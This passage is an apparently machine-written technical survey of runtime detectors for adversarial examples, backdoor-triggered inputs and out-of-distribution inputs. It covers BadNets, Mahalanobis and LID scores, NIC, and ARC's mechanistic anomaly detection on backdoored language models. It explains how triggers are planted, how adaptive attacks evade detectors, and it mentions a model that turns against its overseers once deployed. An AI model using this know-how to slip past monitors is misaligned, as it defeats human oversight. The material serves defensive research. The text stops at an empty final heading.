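# How detecting backdoor triggers relates to detecting adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs

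## Adversarial examples, triggered inputs and out-of-distribution inputs

A runtime detector runs alongside a deployed machine-learning model and accepts or flags each input. Researchers have built such detectors for three kinds of input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly and for that input alone, so that an unmodified model gets it wrong. A triggered input contains a trigger, which is a pattern or feature that activates a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker put into the model earlier, by tampering with its training or its weights, and that stays hidden until the trigger appears. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, whether or not anyone intended it to. Mostly separate groups of researchers have studied the three kinds, though their detectors often rely on the same measurements.

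### A traffic-sign classifier and three ways to fool it

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to fool a classifier that identifies traffic signs from camera images. The stickers look like graffiti, but an algorithm had designed them for that particular classifier, which nobody had tampered with. The classifier misread the sign as the attackers intended in every image from the lab test and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

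Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, caused a similar misreading with a plain yellow square the size of a Post-it note. They could use such a simple trigger because they had trained the network themselves, on data in which stop signs with the square were labelled "speed limit". The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on ordinary images averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on unaltered data, so a buyer who tested it only on ordinary images would not have noticed the backdoor. When they put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

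The square has little effect on a network without the backdoor. In a companion experiment, where the square was meant to produce a random wrong label, the backdoored network classified 1.3% of the marked images correctly, while the clean network classified 82.0% correctly. So whether an input counts as triggered depends on the model that receives it.

Out-of-distribution inputs can arise without an attacker. If the camera photographs a cow, a classifier that can only output types of traffic sign has no correct answer available, but it will still choose a sign, often with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

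### The definitions

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for a clean input and $y$ for its correct label. An adversarial example is an input $x + d$ such that

$$f(x+d) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad D(x,\, x+d) \leq \epsilon,$$

where $D$ measures how far the altered input lies from the original and $\epsilon$ caps that distance. The attacker works out $d$ for each $x$, and $f$ stays as it is. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain that the cap stands in for something harder to write down, namely that the change should leave the true answer alone. It is not always the right stand-in. An attacker who disguises malware may alter the file a great deal, so long as the program still does its damage.

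For backdoors, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, define two objects, a backdoored model $G$ and a function $T$ that adds the trigger. With $F$ for the honest model and $R$ for the output the attacker wants,

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} F(x) & \text{if } x \text{ carries no trigger} \\ R & \text{if } x \text{ is the output of } T. \end{cases}$$

A common form of the trigger function is $T(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot p$, where the mask $m$ marks the pixels to overwrite, $p$ holds the pattern, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For the yellow square, $m$ selects a patch low on the sign and $p$ is yellow. The attacker fixes $T$ in advance and then alters the model until it responds to the trigger. In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) write adversarial and backdoor attacks as optimisation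 problems. The adversarial attacker searches only for a perturbation, while the backdoor attacker searches for a trigger and new model parameters together.

An OOD input is drawn from some distribution $P'$ other than the training distribution $P$, but it is hard to decide which differences between the two should count. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class the model never learned (the cow), from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the inputs look different (a stop sign in snow). *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) keeps the same division. Most work on OOD detection targets semantic shift, because people usually want a model to classify the snowy stop sign correctly rather than reject it. Yang and colleagues list adversarial examples under covariate shift.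 An adversarial example is therefore an OOD input if the term covers both kinds of shift, but not in the more common usage, which covers only semantic shift.

Triggered inputs are hard to place in these categories. A stop sign with a Post-it on it is still a stop sign, which suggests covariate shift. But if the attacker poisoned the training set, the network was trained on many such images, so they are not out of distribution relative to its training data. They are unusual only compared with whatever clean samples the defender has, and this comparison lets theorists treat backdoor detection and OOD detection as one problem of statistical hypothesis testing.

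Backdoor attacks differ from adversarial examples in that someone has altered the model, but the two overlap somewhat. Attackers can compute "universal" perturbations, single patterns that fool an unaltered model on most images, according to the taxonomy of machine learning attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. A change that works on many inputs is therefore not proof of a backdoor. Backdoor triggers can also vary in pattern and position from one input to the next, as in the dynamic backdoors that Li and colleagues describe. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that some attacks need both a poisoned model and a perturbation crafted at test time.

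### Feature space

Many detectors compare inputs by the activations they produce inside the network rather than by their pixels. A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, and each neuron in a layer outputs a number, called its activation. Together, a layer's activations are the coordinates of a point in the network's feature space. Inputs that the network processes similarly lie close together in this space, even if they look different to a person, and a detector can measure how far a new input lies from known clean ones.

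The backdoored sign classifier shows why this appeals to people who build trigger detectors. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that fired if and only if the trigger was in the image. This is about as clear a signal as a detector could have, although the attack was not designed to hide it.

Jin and colleagues add that the definitions imply different distances from the model's decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. An attacker who wants the smallest possible $d$ stops as soon as the input crosses the boundary, so adversarial examples tend to sit just past it. A trigger has to move every input across with one fixed pattern, so triggered inputs tend to land well beyond it.

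### What the attacker controls and what the defender has

A threat model is the set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge on which a defence is based. The three kinds of input differ most in the attacker capabilities they require. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test inputs, though an attacker can also insert a backdoor through the training code or the weights.

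| | Adversarial example | Triggered input | OOD input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road-sign case | Stop sign with computed stickers | Stop sign with the yellow square | Photograph of a cow |
| Who causes it | An attacker, at the time of use | An attacker who reached the model earlier | Often nobody |
| What the attacker controls | The input | The input, and also training data, code or weights | Nothing, unless someone picks the input on purpose |
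| When the attacker commits | After training, input by input | Before deployment, when the model learns the trigger | Does not apply |
| One change for all inputs? | Usually not | Usually yes | No change: the whole input is foreign |
| What the defender has | The model and clean samples; can generate attacks to practise on | The model or only its outputs, few or no clean samples, no example of the trigger | The model and clean samples; can collect stand-in outliers |

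Timing matters because a backdoor attacker usually has to choose a trigger before seeing how the deployed system will check its inputs, and some researchers base an argument on this.

The last row of the table matters at least as much. To detect adversarial examples, a defender can run known attacks on the model and train a detector on the results. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, report that earlier reviews treat such "supervised" detectors as a separate category. The equivalent for OOD inputs is outlier exposure, which Yang and colleagues describe as training with a collected set of OOD samples. Outlier exposure generally performs much better than training without such samples, although the gain depends on how closely they resemble the OOD inputs that appear later. A defender can't collect comparable examples of triggered inputs,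 because only the attacker knows the trigger.

Recent trigger detectors assume that the defender has little information. *TimeGuard* (2026) lists four stages at which a defender can act, in order: cleaning the data, training defensively, repairing the finished model and detecting triggers at runtime. A defender at the last stage often had no control over the earlier ones. *SpecGuard* (2026), a detector for language models, assumes a small amount of benign traffic and no knowledge of the trigger, the poisoned examples or the training data. The method in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) does not need even clean samples and works only from queries to the model. *STEP* (2026), which screens audio inputs, assumes that the defender sees output labels without confidence scores and does not know whether the model has a backdoor. If most deployed models have no backdoor, a detector of this sort will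 run mostly on models where every alarm is false.

### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

A runtime detector typically computes a score $s(x)$ for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of bad inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more bad inputs but also raises more false alarms. This trade-off is unavoidable unless the scores of harmless and bad inputs don't overlap. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds. Carlini and colleagues ask that evaluations of any defence that rejects inputs include one.

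Comparing error rates across papers requires knowing which class each paper treats as "positive". Much of the OOD literature uses normal inputs as the positive class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), for example, reports the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, which is the share of OOD images the detector accepts as normal when it accepts 95% of normal images. If OOD images were the positive class, the same figure would be the false-negative rate at a 5% false-positive rate.

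The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that the detector scores a random bad input as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the simplest score available, the probability the classifier assigns to its own answer, and treated low values as suspicious. On the digit classifier and random noise, this reached an AUROC of 0.90 even though the classifier was 91% confident about the noise, because real digits tended to get even higher confidence. AUROC depends only on how the score ranks inputs, so it can be high even when the individual scores mean very little.

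Detectors with the same AUROC can also perform very differently in deployment. Suppose one detector ranks 95% of triggered inputs above every clean input and the other 5% below every clean input. A second detector ranks every triggered input above 95% of clean inputs and below the other 5%. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the first catches 95% of the triggered inputs and the second catches none. Hendrycks and Gimpel also warn that AUROC is not ideal when good and bad inputs differ greatly in number. If ten images in a million carry a trigger, a false-positive rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms and at most ten detections.

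There is a further problem with the words "random bad input". An attacker does not choose at random.

### White-box and adaptive attacks

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector it must evade. People often conflate the two. NIST's definition of white-box knowledge includes adaptive attacks, while Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, criticised papers that claimed "white-box" security against attackers who did not know a defence was present. Aldahdooh and colleagues use one scale for knowledge of the model and another for knowledge of the detector, with zero, limited and perfect knowledge as the levels on the detector scale. Separate scales seem clearer, since an attacker can know every weight of a classifier but nothing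 about its detector.

Carlini and colleagues hold that only adaptive evaluations give much evidence of security. They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A detector may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers for each input, but not its design. Passing an adaptive test run by the detector's own designers is also weak evidence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen of the published defences they examined, even though the papers proposing them had attempted such tests.

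The same standard means something different for each kind of input. Someone who builds adversarial examples can adapt at test time by searching for a $d$ that fools both the classifier and the detector. A backdoor attacker adapts mainly by choosing the trigger and shaping the training so that triggered inputs look ordinary to the detector. An OOD input such as the photograph of the cow does not adapt by itself, but a person can perturb it so that an OOD detector accepts it. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, treat resistance to that attack as a separate research problem, robust OOD detection.

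### Where the views part

Researchers disagree on four questions about how much these three problems have in common. The first is whether the inputs share some measurable oddity in how a model processes them, which a detector could look for regardless of the kind of input. The second is whether trigger detectors still work under adaptive attacks, since defences against adversarial examples have fared badly. The third is whether a proof that detection is possible or impossible for one kind of input carries over to another. The fourth is whether a single detector can do all three jobs at an acceptable false-positive rate.

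## The view that all three are anomalies one method can catch

A stop sign with computed stickers, a stop sign with a yellow square and a photograph of a cow look different, but a classifier may process all three in an unusual way. An ordinary speed-limit sign activates neurons that respond to digits, and those neurons lead to the answer "speed limit". The other three pictures contain no digits, so if the classifier calls them speed-limit signs, it must have reached that answer by another route. A defender could therefore describe the routes that clean inputs take to each answer and flag any input that takes a different one.

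This approach is appealing because the defender doesn't need to know what an attack looks like. That would help most with triggers, since only the attacker has an example to learn from. Karunanayake and colleagues give practical reasons for covering adversarial and OOD inputs with a single method. One mechanism takes fewer resources to run and maintain than two, and a small, simple defence is easier to secure. They also expect the two kinds of input to show similar patterns, so a detector could apply what it learns from one to the other. This last claim is empirical, and several groups have tried to support it by measuring how models process normal inputs.

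### Density and dimension in feature space

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from the idea that natural images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel combinations. A perturbation that changes the model's answer without changing what the picture shows must, they argued, push the image off that surface. To measure this, they took the activations $\phi(x)$ of the last hidden layer, looked up the class $t$ that the model had predicted, and compared the input with every training image $x_i$ of that class:

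$$\hat{K}(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2 / \sigma^2\right).$$

This is a kernel density estimate. A training image at the same point adds 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets what counts as distant. A low total for an image the model classifies as "speed limit" means few real speed-limit signs lie near it.

When Feinman and colleagues followed handwritten digits through an attack that works in many small steps, the density for the true class fell and the density for the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed near the step where the predicted label changed. The altered image moves towards the wrong class but stops short of it, and the detector relies on the remaining gap. This gap disappears if the image gets very close to the wrong class, so they also measured how much the network's output varied over 50 runs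 with random neurons switched off. The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.86 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 0.90 on SVHN (house numbers).

One attack that Feinman and colleagues tested kept altering images well after the label had changed. On CIFAR-10, only 4% of the resulting images had higher output variation than the originals, but 98.8% had lower density. Feinman and colleagues did not test triggered inputs, but these also tend to lie well past the decision boundary, so density seems like the better measure for detecting them.

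They described their method as oblivious to the attack algorithm, but they fitted the rule that combines the two measurements on examples of all four attacks they went on to test. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, soon evaded the density score on MNIST and found that on CIFAR-10 it missed their attack even when they did not try to evade it.

Density can also miss a difference in the arrangement of an input's neighbours. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, drew a normal point and an adversarial one with the same number of neighbours at the same average distance, so that density could not tell them apart. They proposed measuring how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies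 its volume by eight, so the growth rate reveals a dimension. If $r_i(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest clean neighbour, the estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from $k$ neighbours is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\left(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\right)}.$$

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimate of about 1.7. Four neighbours at 3.4, 3.7, 3.9 and 4 give about 15, because the number of neighbours rises from zero to four over a small increase in radius. Clean images vary in a limited number of ways, but an attacker can alter every pixel independently. An adversarial example therefore tends to lie just off the surface of clean images, with neighbours from several parts of it, so its LID should be high.

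The detector computes one LID value per layer, comparing each input with a random batch of 100 clean images, and feeds the values to a logistic regression. Its AUROC against the strongest attack in the study was 0.99 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.94 for Feinman and colleagues' combination. This regression also needed adversarial examples for training, but when Ma, Li and colleagues trained it only on the simplest attack, it still reached 0.93 against the strongest one. They took this as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensions. The result gives some support to the one-method view, at least among adversarial examples. But in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found the measure ineffective on adversarial examples that an attacker had made using a different network.

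### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, were the first to report good results on both kinds of input with one score. They summarise each class by the average of its activations, and all classes together by one shared covariance matrix, which records how far activations normally spread in each direction. With $f(x)$ for the activations, $N_c$ for the number of training images in class $c$ and $N$ for the total,

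$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)^\top.$$

The score of a new input is minus its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\hat\mu_c).$$

Unlike ordinary distance, this distance uses the matrix $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$, so a deviation counts as large only if clean inputs rarely deviate that way. Suppose the layer has two neurons, and activations average $(0, 0)$ for stop signs and $(12, 0)$ for speed-limit signs. Within each class, the two neurons' activations are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, so the covariance matrix has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal. Input A has activations $(4, 0)$ and input B has $(0, 4)$, so both are 4 units from the stop-sign average in ordinary distance.

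- For A, the squared distance to the stop signs is $4^2/4 + 0 = 4$, and to the speed-limit signs $8^2/4 = 16$. The nearest class is "stop" and $M = -4$.
- For B, the squared distance to the stop signs is $0 + 4^2/0.25 = 64$, and to the speed-limit signs $12^2/4 + 64 = 100$. The nearest class is again "stop", but $M = -64$.

If the activations followed a Gaussian distribution, about 95% of clean stop signs would score above $-6$. A threshold of $-6$ accepts A and flags B, even though ordinary distance would have treated them alike.

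The Gaussian assumption has a theoretical motivation. If each class is Gaussian and all share one covariance, the quadratic term $f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$ is the same for every class and cancels out of the class probabilities. These probabilities then have exactly the form of a softmax, the standard final layer of a classifier. This does not prove that a softmax classifier's activations are Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues say only that they might be. As a check, they classified images by the nearest class average in Mahalanobis distance and got about the same accuracy as the original network.

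Two additions made a large difference. Before scoring an input, the detector moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the score,

$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x M(x)),$$

which in practice separates clean images from foreign ones more widely. It also computes a score $M_\ell$ at several layers and adds them up with weights, as $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the OOD images, the plain score caught 54.5% of the OOD images at a false-positive rate of 5%. Adding the pixel step raised this to 92.3%, and adding the layers as well raised it to 96.4%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence score caught 32.5%.

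The weights $\alpha_\ell$ complicate the word "unified". Lee and colleagues chose them by logistic regression on labelled examples of what the detector was supposed to catch: OOD images from the same source as the test images, or adversarial examples from the same attack. Karunanayake and colleagues accordingly describe the result as one method with different sets of parameters. To find out how much the examples mattered, Lee and colleagues also tuned the OOD detector using only adversarial examples from FGSM, a simple one-step attack. The results for their ResNet network, as the share of OOD images caught at a 5% false-positive rate, were:

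| Network trained on | OOD images | Tuned on the same OOD source | Tuned on FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 90.9% | 56.6% |

The drop in performance was mostly small with ten classes but severe with a hundred. Even then, the detector did better than its main competitor of the time under the same restriction.

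The pattern was similar for adversarial examples. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the score's AUROC against Carlini and Wagner's attack was 0.96, compared with 0.82 for LID. Tuning on FGSM alone lowered the score's AUROC only to 0.94. The same restriction lowered it from 0.92 to 0.78 against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that works. A detector built on kernel density and the model's confidence generalised far worse. After training on FGSM, its AUROC against the many-step attack was 0.16, so it usually ranked adversarial examples as less suspicious than clean images. These were leading results in 2018 and made the one-method view credible, but they didn't show how well the score would work for a defender with no examples to tune on.

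Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove that dependence. For each class, they fitted a tight sphere around the activations of clean inputs at an early layer and another at a layer just before the output, then weighted the two scores equally. They used an early layer because OOD images tend to stand out there, while an adversarial example starts as a clean image and may separate only near the output. Their detector needs no attack examples, but they used a mixed set of OOD images to choose the early layer. It beat earlier methods in most of their tests on OOD images, adversarial examples and noise.

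### Consistency between layers

Distance scores describe where an input ends up in each layer. *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) also describes how the input gets from one layer to the next. It adapts two checks from software security, which test whether a program's variables stay within sensible bounds and whether each instruction follows one of its permitted predecessors. The equivalents for a neural network are "value invariants", the usual activations within a layer, and "provenance invariants", the usual relation between the neurons active in one layer and those active in the next.

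Modelling that relation directly is impractical, since a single layer may have hundreds of thousands of neurons. NIC (short for neural-network invariant checking) uses a shortcut with four steps:

1. For each layer, cut the network off there and attach a new output layer. Train only this new part, so that it guesses the class from the features available at that depth.
2. Run clean training inputs through all these cut-off classifiers and record the guesses from each pair of consecutive layers.
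3. Fit a one-class model, which learns a boundary around normal data without seeing any abnormal data, to each layer's activations and to each pair of guesses.
4. At runtime, check the new input against all of these models and combine their verdicts.

Ma, Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that recognises birds, bats and dogs. An early layer detects features such as wings, fur and teeth, and the next detects "two wings" or "four legs". For a bird, the early layer's features may well suggest a bat and the next layer's a bird, so NIC accepts that pair of predictions. A change from dog to bird is suspicious, even if each layer's activations would look normal separately.

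NIC fits the one-method view better than the earlier detectors do, because it learns only from clean inputs. Aldahdooh and colleagues therefore list it as unsupervised, but they put kernel density, LID and the Mahalanobis score among the methods that train on attacks. NIC also treats triggers as part of the same problem. Ma, Liu and colleagues included a backdoor among their eleven attacks, reasoning that a defender who does not know whether the model has a backdoor cannot tell a trigger from an adversarial patch. They expected the provenance check to catch the backdoor, since the attacker had altered weights at particular layers to create a new path to the target class. They report detection accuracy above 90% on all eleven attacks. False-positive rates were under 4% in most cases and under 15% on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, though a 15% rate would produce many false alarms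 in a deployed system.

### From image outliers to backdoors

Researchers adapted distance scores to backdoor detection with few changes. In 2019 Subedar and colleagues applied one to the activations of image models to detect data poisoning. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, describe their Mahalanobis detector as a version of that method. Their detector differs from Lee and colleagues' score mainly in measuring the distance to a single average of all trusted data, because a language model has no fixed list of classes to compare with.

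A 2021 method by Hayase and colleagues uses the covariance matrix differently. It first rescales the activations so that clean data spread equally in every direction. If a batch of new inputs then spreads unusually far in one direction, the batch may contain anomalies. The resulting "quantum entropy" score is a compromise between the Mahalanobis distance and the distance along that direction. Hayase and colleagues designed the method for a defender who has no trusted data but can assume that poisoned examples are rare. Johnston and colleagues also adapted this method, modifying it for a setting with trusted data and many anomalies.

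These scores require only that triggered inputs produce activations unlike those of trusted inputs. Because none of the scores is defined in terms of a trigger, they are easy to apply to other kinds of bad input.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The most general form of the view comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on theoretical problems in AI safety. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote in November 2022, begins with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Sometimes the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. Sometimes it does so because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. The predicted pictures are identical, so nobody can separate the two cases by looking at the output. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem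 of getting a model to report what it has worked out about the diamond.)

Christiano proposes finding the normal reason for the model's prediction on trusted data, then checking whether the prediction on each new input has the same reason. In the general version, a function $f$ measures some property of the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a visible diamond. For a new input $x^*$, the method checks how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on trusted data. Christiano stresses that the method looks for abnormal processing rather than strange inputs, since a model may process an odd-looking input normally or an innocent-looking one abnormally.

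A real model's behavior has many reasons behind it, so ARC suggests a cautious rule. If the developers are confident that bad reasons account for at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the trusted cases, they consider every set of reasons that explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of those cases, and flag a new input if any such set fails to explain it. For example, suppose $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and three reasons account for 70%, 29.5% and 0.5% of the cases in which the diamond appears safe. The first two together explain 99.5%, which is above the 99% threshold, so the rule flags any input that depends on the third. It accepts an input that depends on the second, because the other two together explain only 70.5%.

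Backdoor detection is the first test problem on ARC's list. A backdoored model has two clearly different mechanisms, and anyone can check whether a method tells them apart. The problem is also much easier than finding a backdoor in a model that nobody has triggered, since the detector sees the triggered input and only has to recognise it. ARC's larger concern is a model that behaves well in training because this serves its own aims, then stops once deployed. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu of ARC, describes the hope that strange events inside a network could give warning of such a "treacherous turn". If the good and bad behaviour come from different mechanisms, a detector that works on backdoors might also catch this change.

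The weak point is the word "reason". Christiano wrote that ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and that finding explanations for a large model might be impossible. People who wanted to test the idea on real models therefore had to replace explanations with something simpler.

### The "quirky" language models

Johnston and colleagues tested detectors that use statistics of the model's activations. They fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group ("Alice-like" names) and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another ("Bob-like" names). They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names. The new names mattered because, with a single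 Alice and a single Bob, a detector could score well just by identifying which name was present. Adding names made detection harder on most of the datasets, and much harder on some.

Averaged over the datasets, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. The best detectors that used only trusted data reached 0.85 and 0.76. The quantum entropy score reached 0.94 and 0.79, but it also used the unlabelled test questions, which a detector in live use would not have in advance.

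Detection varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On every arithmetic dataset, at least one detector was perfect or nearly perfect for each model. On questions about city populations and on judging sentiment, Llama had learned the faulty behaviour, but the detectors averaged 0.49 and 0.53, no better than guessing. Trying more kinds of detector did not help much. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results correlated at 0.97 with those of another outlier score and at 0.99 with those of a detector that counts previously unseen features. Most methods that start from activations seem to draw the same distinctions.

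One result does favour the mechanistic reading. On some questions the faulty rule gives the right answer, so you can't tell from the output alone that the model used it. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did no worse on these questions (0.83) than on those where the answers differed (0.79). It was therefore detecting something other than a wrong answer, as ARC's proposal requires, although that could still be a general property of Bob-like names. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use would need better detectors and better tests.

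### Three assumptions, and the rare but harmless input

All these methods assume that the trusted sample covers normal behaviour. Two of the quirky datasets accidentally test this assumption. Their correct answers were almost all "true" in the trusted questions and almost all "false" in the test questions, so even normal behaviour looked different. On Mistral, detectors averaged 0.52 on one of these datasets and 0.91 on the other, so an unrepresentative trusted sample can apparently ruin detection but doesn't always.

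They also assume that bad inputs lie apart from clean ones in whatever features the detector measures. For backdoor triggers, this assumption about feature space is called latent separability. Johnston and colleagues measured the separation by dividing the squared distance between the average Alice-like and Bob-like activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Detection therefore seems to depend largely on this separation, which a backdoor attacker can try to prevent during training.

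The remaining assumption, that unusual inputs are suspicious, is the easiest to dispute, because harmless inputs can also be unusual. Examples include a stop sign half covered in snow and a correctly solved problem of a type missing from the trusted sample. In the example with three reasons, the method flags the reason that accounts for 0.5% of cases, whether it is camera tampering or a harmless quirk of the lighting.

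Defenders of the view can reply that developers can show the detector harmless oddities in advance. Feinman and colleagues, and Ma, Li and colleagues, counted images with random noise as normal when they trained their detectors, so that the detectors would not learn to flag any disturbance. This works for oddities that someone has thought of. Developers can also update the description of normal behaviour. Lee and colleagues showed that a classifier can take in a new class without retraining the network, by computing the class's average activations and adjusting the shared covariance. A person still has to confirm that the new inputs are harmless, or an attacker could get triggered inputs accepted as normal in the same way.

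ARC replies that looking at mechanisms should cause fewer of these false alarms than looking at inputs. If the classifier recognises the snowy sign by the same letters and octagon as always, its processing is normal. But Christiano concedes that the case is harder if nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the training examples and the model then finds a clever way to stop a thief. The diamond is safe for a new reason, so the detector may rate the defence as just as suspicious as camera tampering. In a comment on Christiano's Alignment Forum post, Vaniver objected that wanting to do things for unusual reasons is the typical important case, not an exception.

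Christiano suggests solving this problem with a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, the camera and the plate agree because of a single fact about the diamond, but when a thief has tampered with both, they agree only because of the tampering. A detector could then accept new reasons for the diamond being safe while still rejecting new reasons for the sensors agreeing. ARC had mostly put this idea aside until it had a working definition of explanation. Christiano adds that flagging every unfamiliar situation may be acceptable for some purposes, provided people can examine the flagged cases before anything irreversible happens.

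## The view that each kind of input needs its own test

Adversarial examples and triggered inputs may be unusual in opposite ways, so a single test for unusual processing, though efficient, may miss one of them. If adversarial examples tend to lie just past the decision boundary, as Jin and colleagues argued, a small further disturbance can push them back across it. Triggered inputs tend to lie well beyond the boundary, because one trigger has to work on every stop sign, at any distance and in any light. They should therefore keep their wrong label through disturbances that would change the label of an ordinary image.

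If this is right, a detector for adversarial examples should flag inputs whose labels change more easily than those of clean inputs, while a trigger detector should flag inputs whose labels change less easily. A detector built for one attack will therefore rate inputs from the other as safer than clean inputs, and will miss them more often than random guessing would.

### Feature squeezing looks for fragile predictions

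Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, started from the observation that images contain much more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker room to hide a perturbation. A "squeezer" removes some of that detail. One squeezer rounds each pixel to fewer brightness levels, so that at one bit every pixel of a handwritten digit becomes black or white. Another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes isolated specks but preserves the edges of objects. The detector runs the classifier on the original image $x$ and on the squeezed image $q(x)$, and compares the two lists of class probabilities $g$:

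$$s(x) = \| g(x) - g(q(x)) \|_1.$$

Suppose the classifier gives "speed limit" 90% and "stop" 10% for the original, and the reverse for the squeezed version. The score is $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$, out of a maximum of 2. A clean stop sign should get nearly the same probabilities before and after squeezing, so its score should be close to 0.

Xu and colleagues combined several squeezers and detected 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at a false-positive rate of around 5%. They used eleven attacks, none of which was adapted to the detector. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports a detection accuracy of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks known at the time.

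Squeezing must not change predictions on clean inputs, but it sometimes does. A small median filter lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 89.3%.

### STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo look for unusual stability

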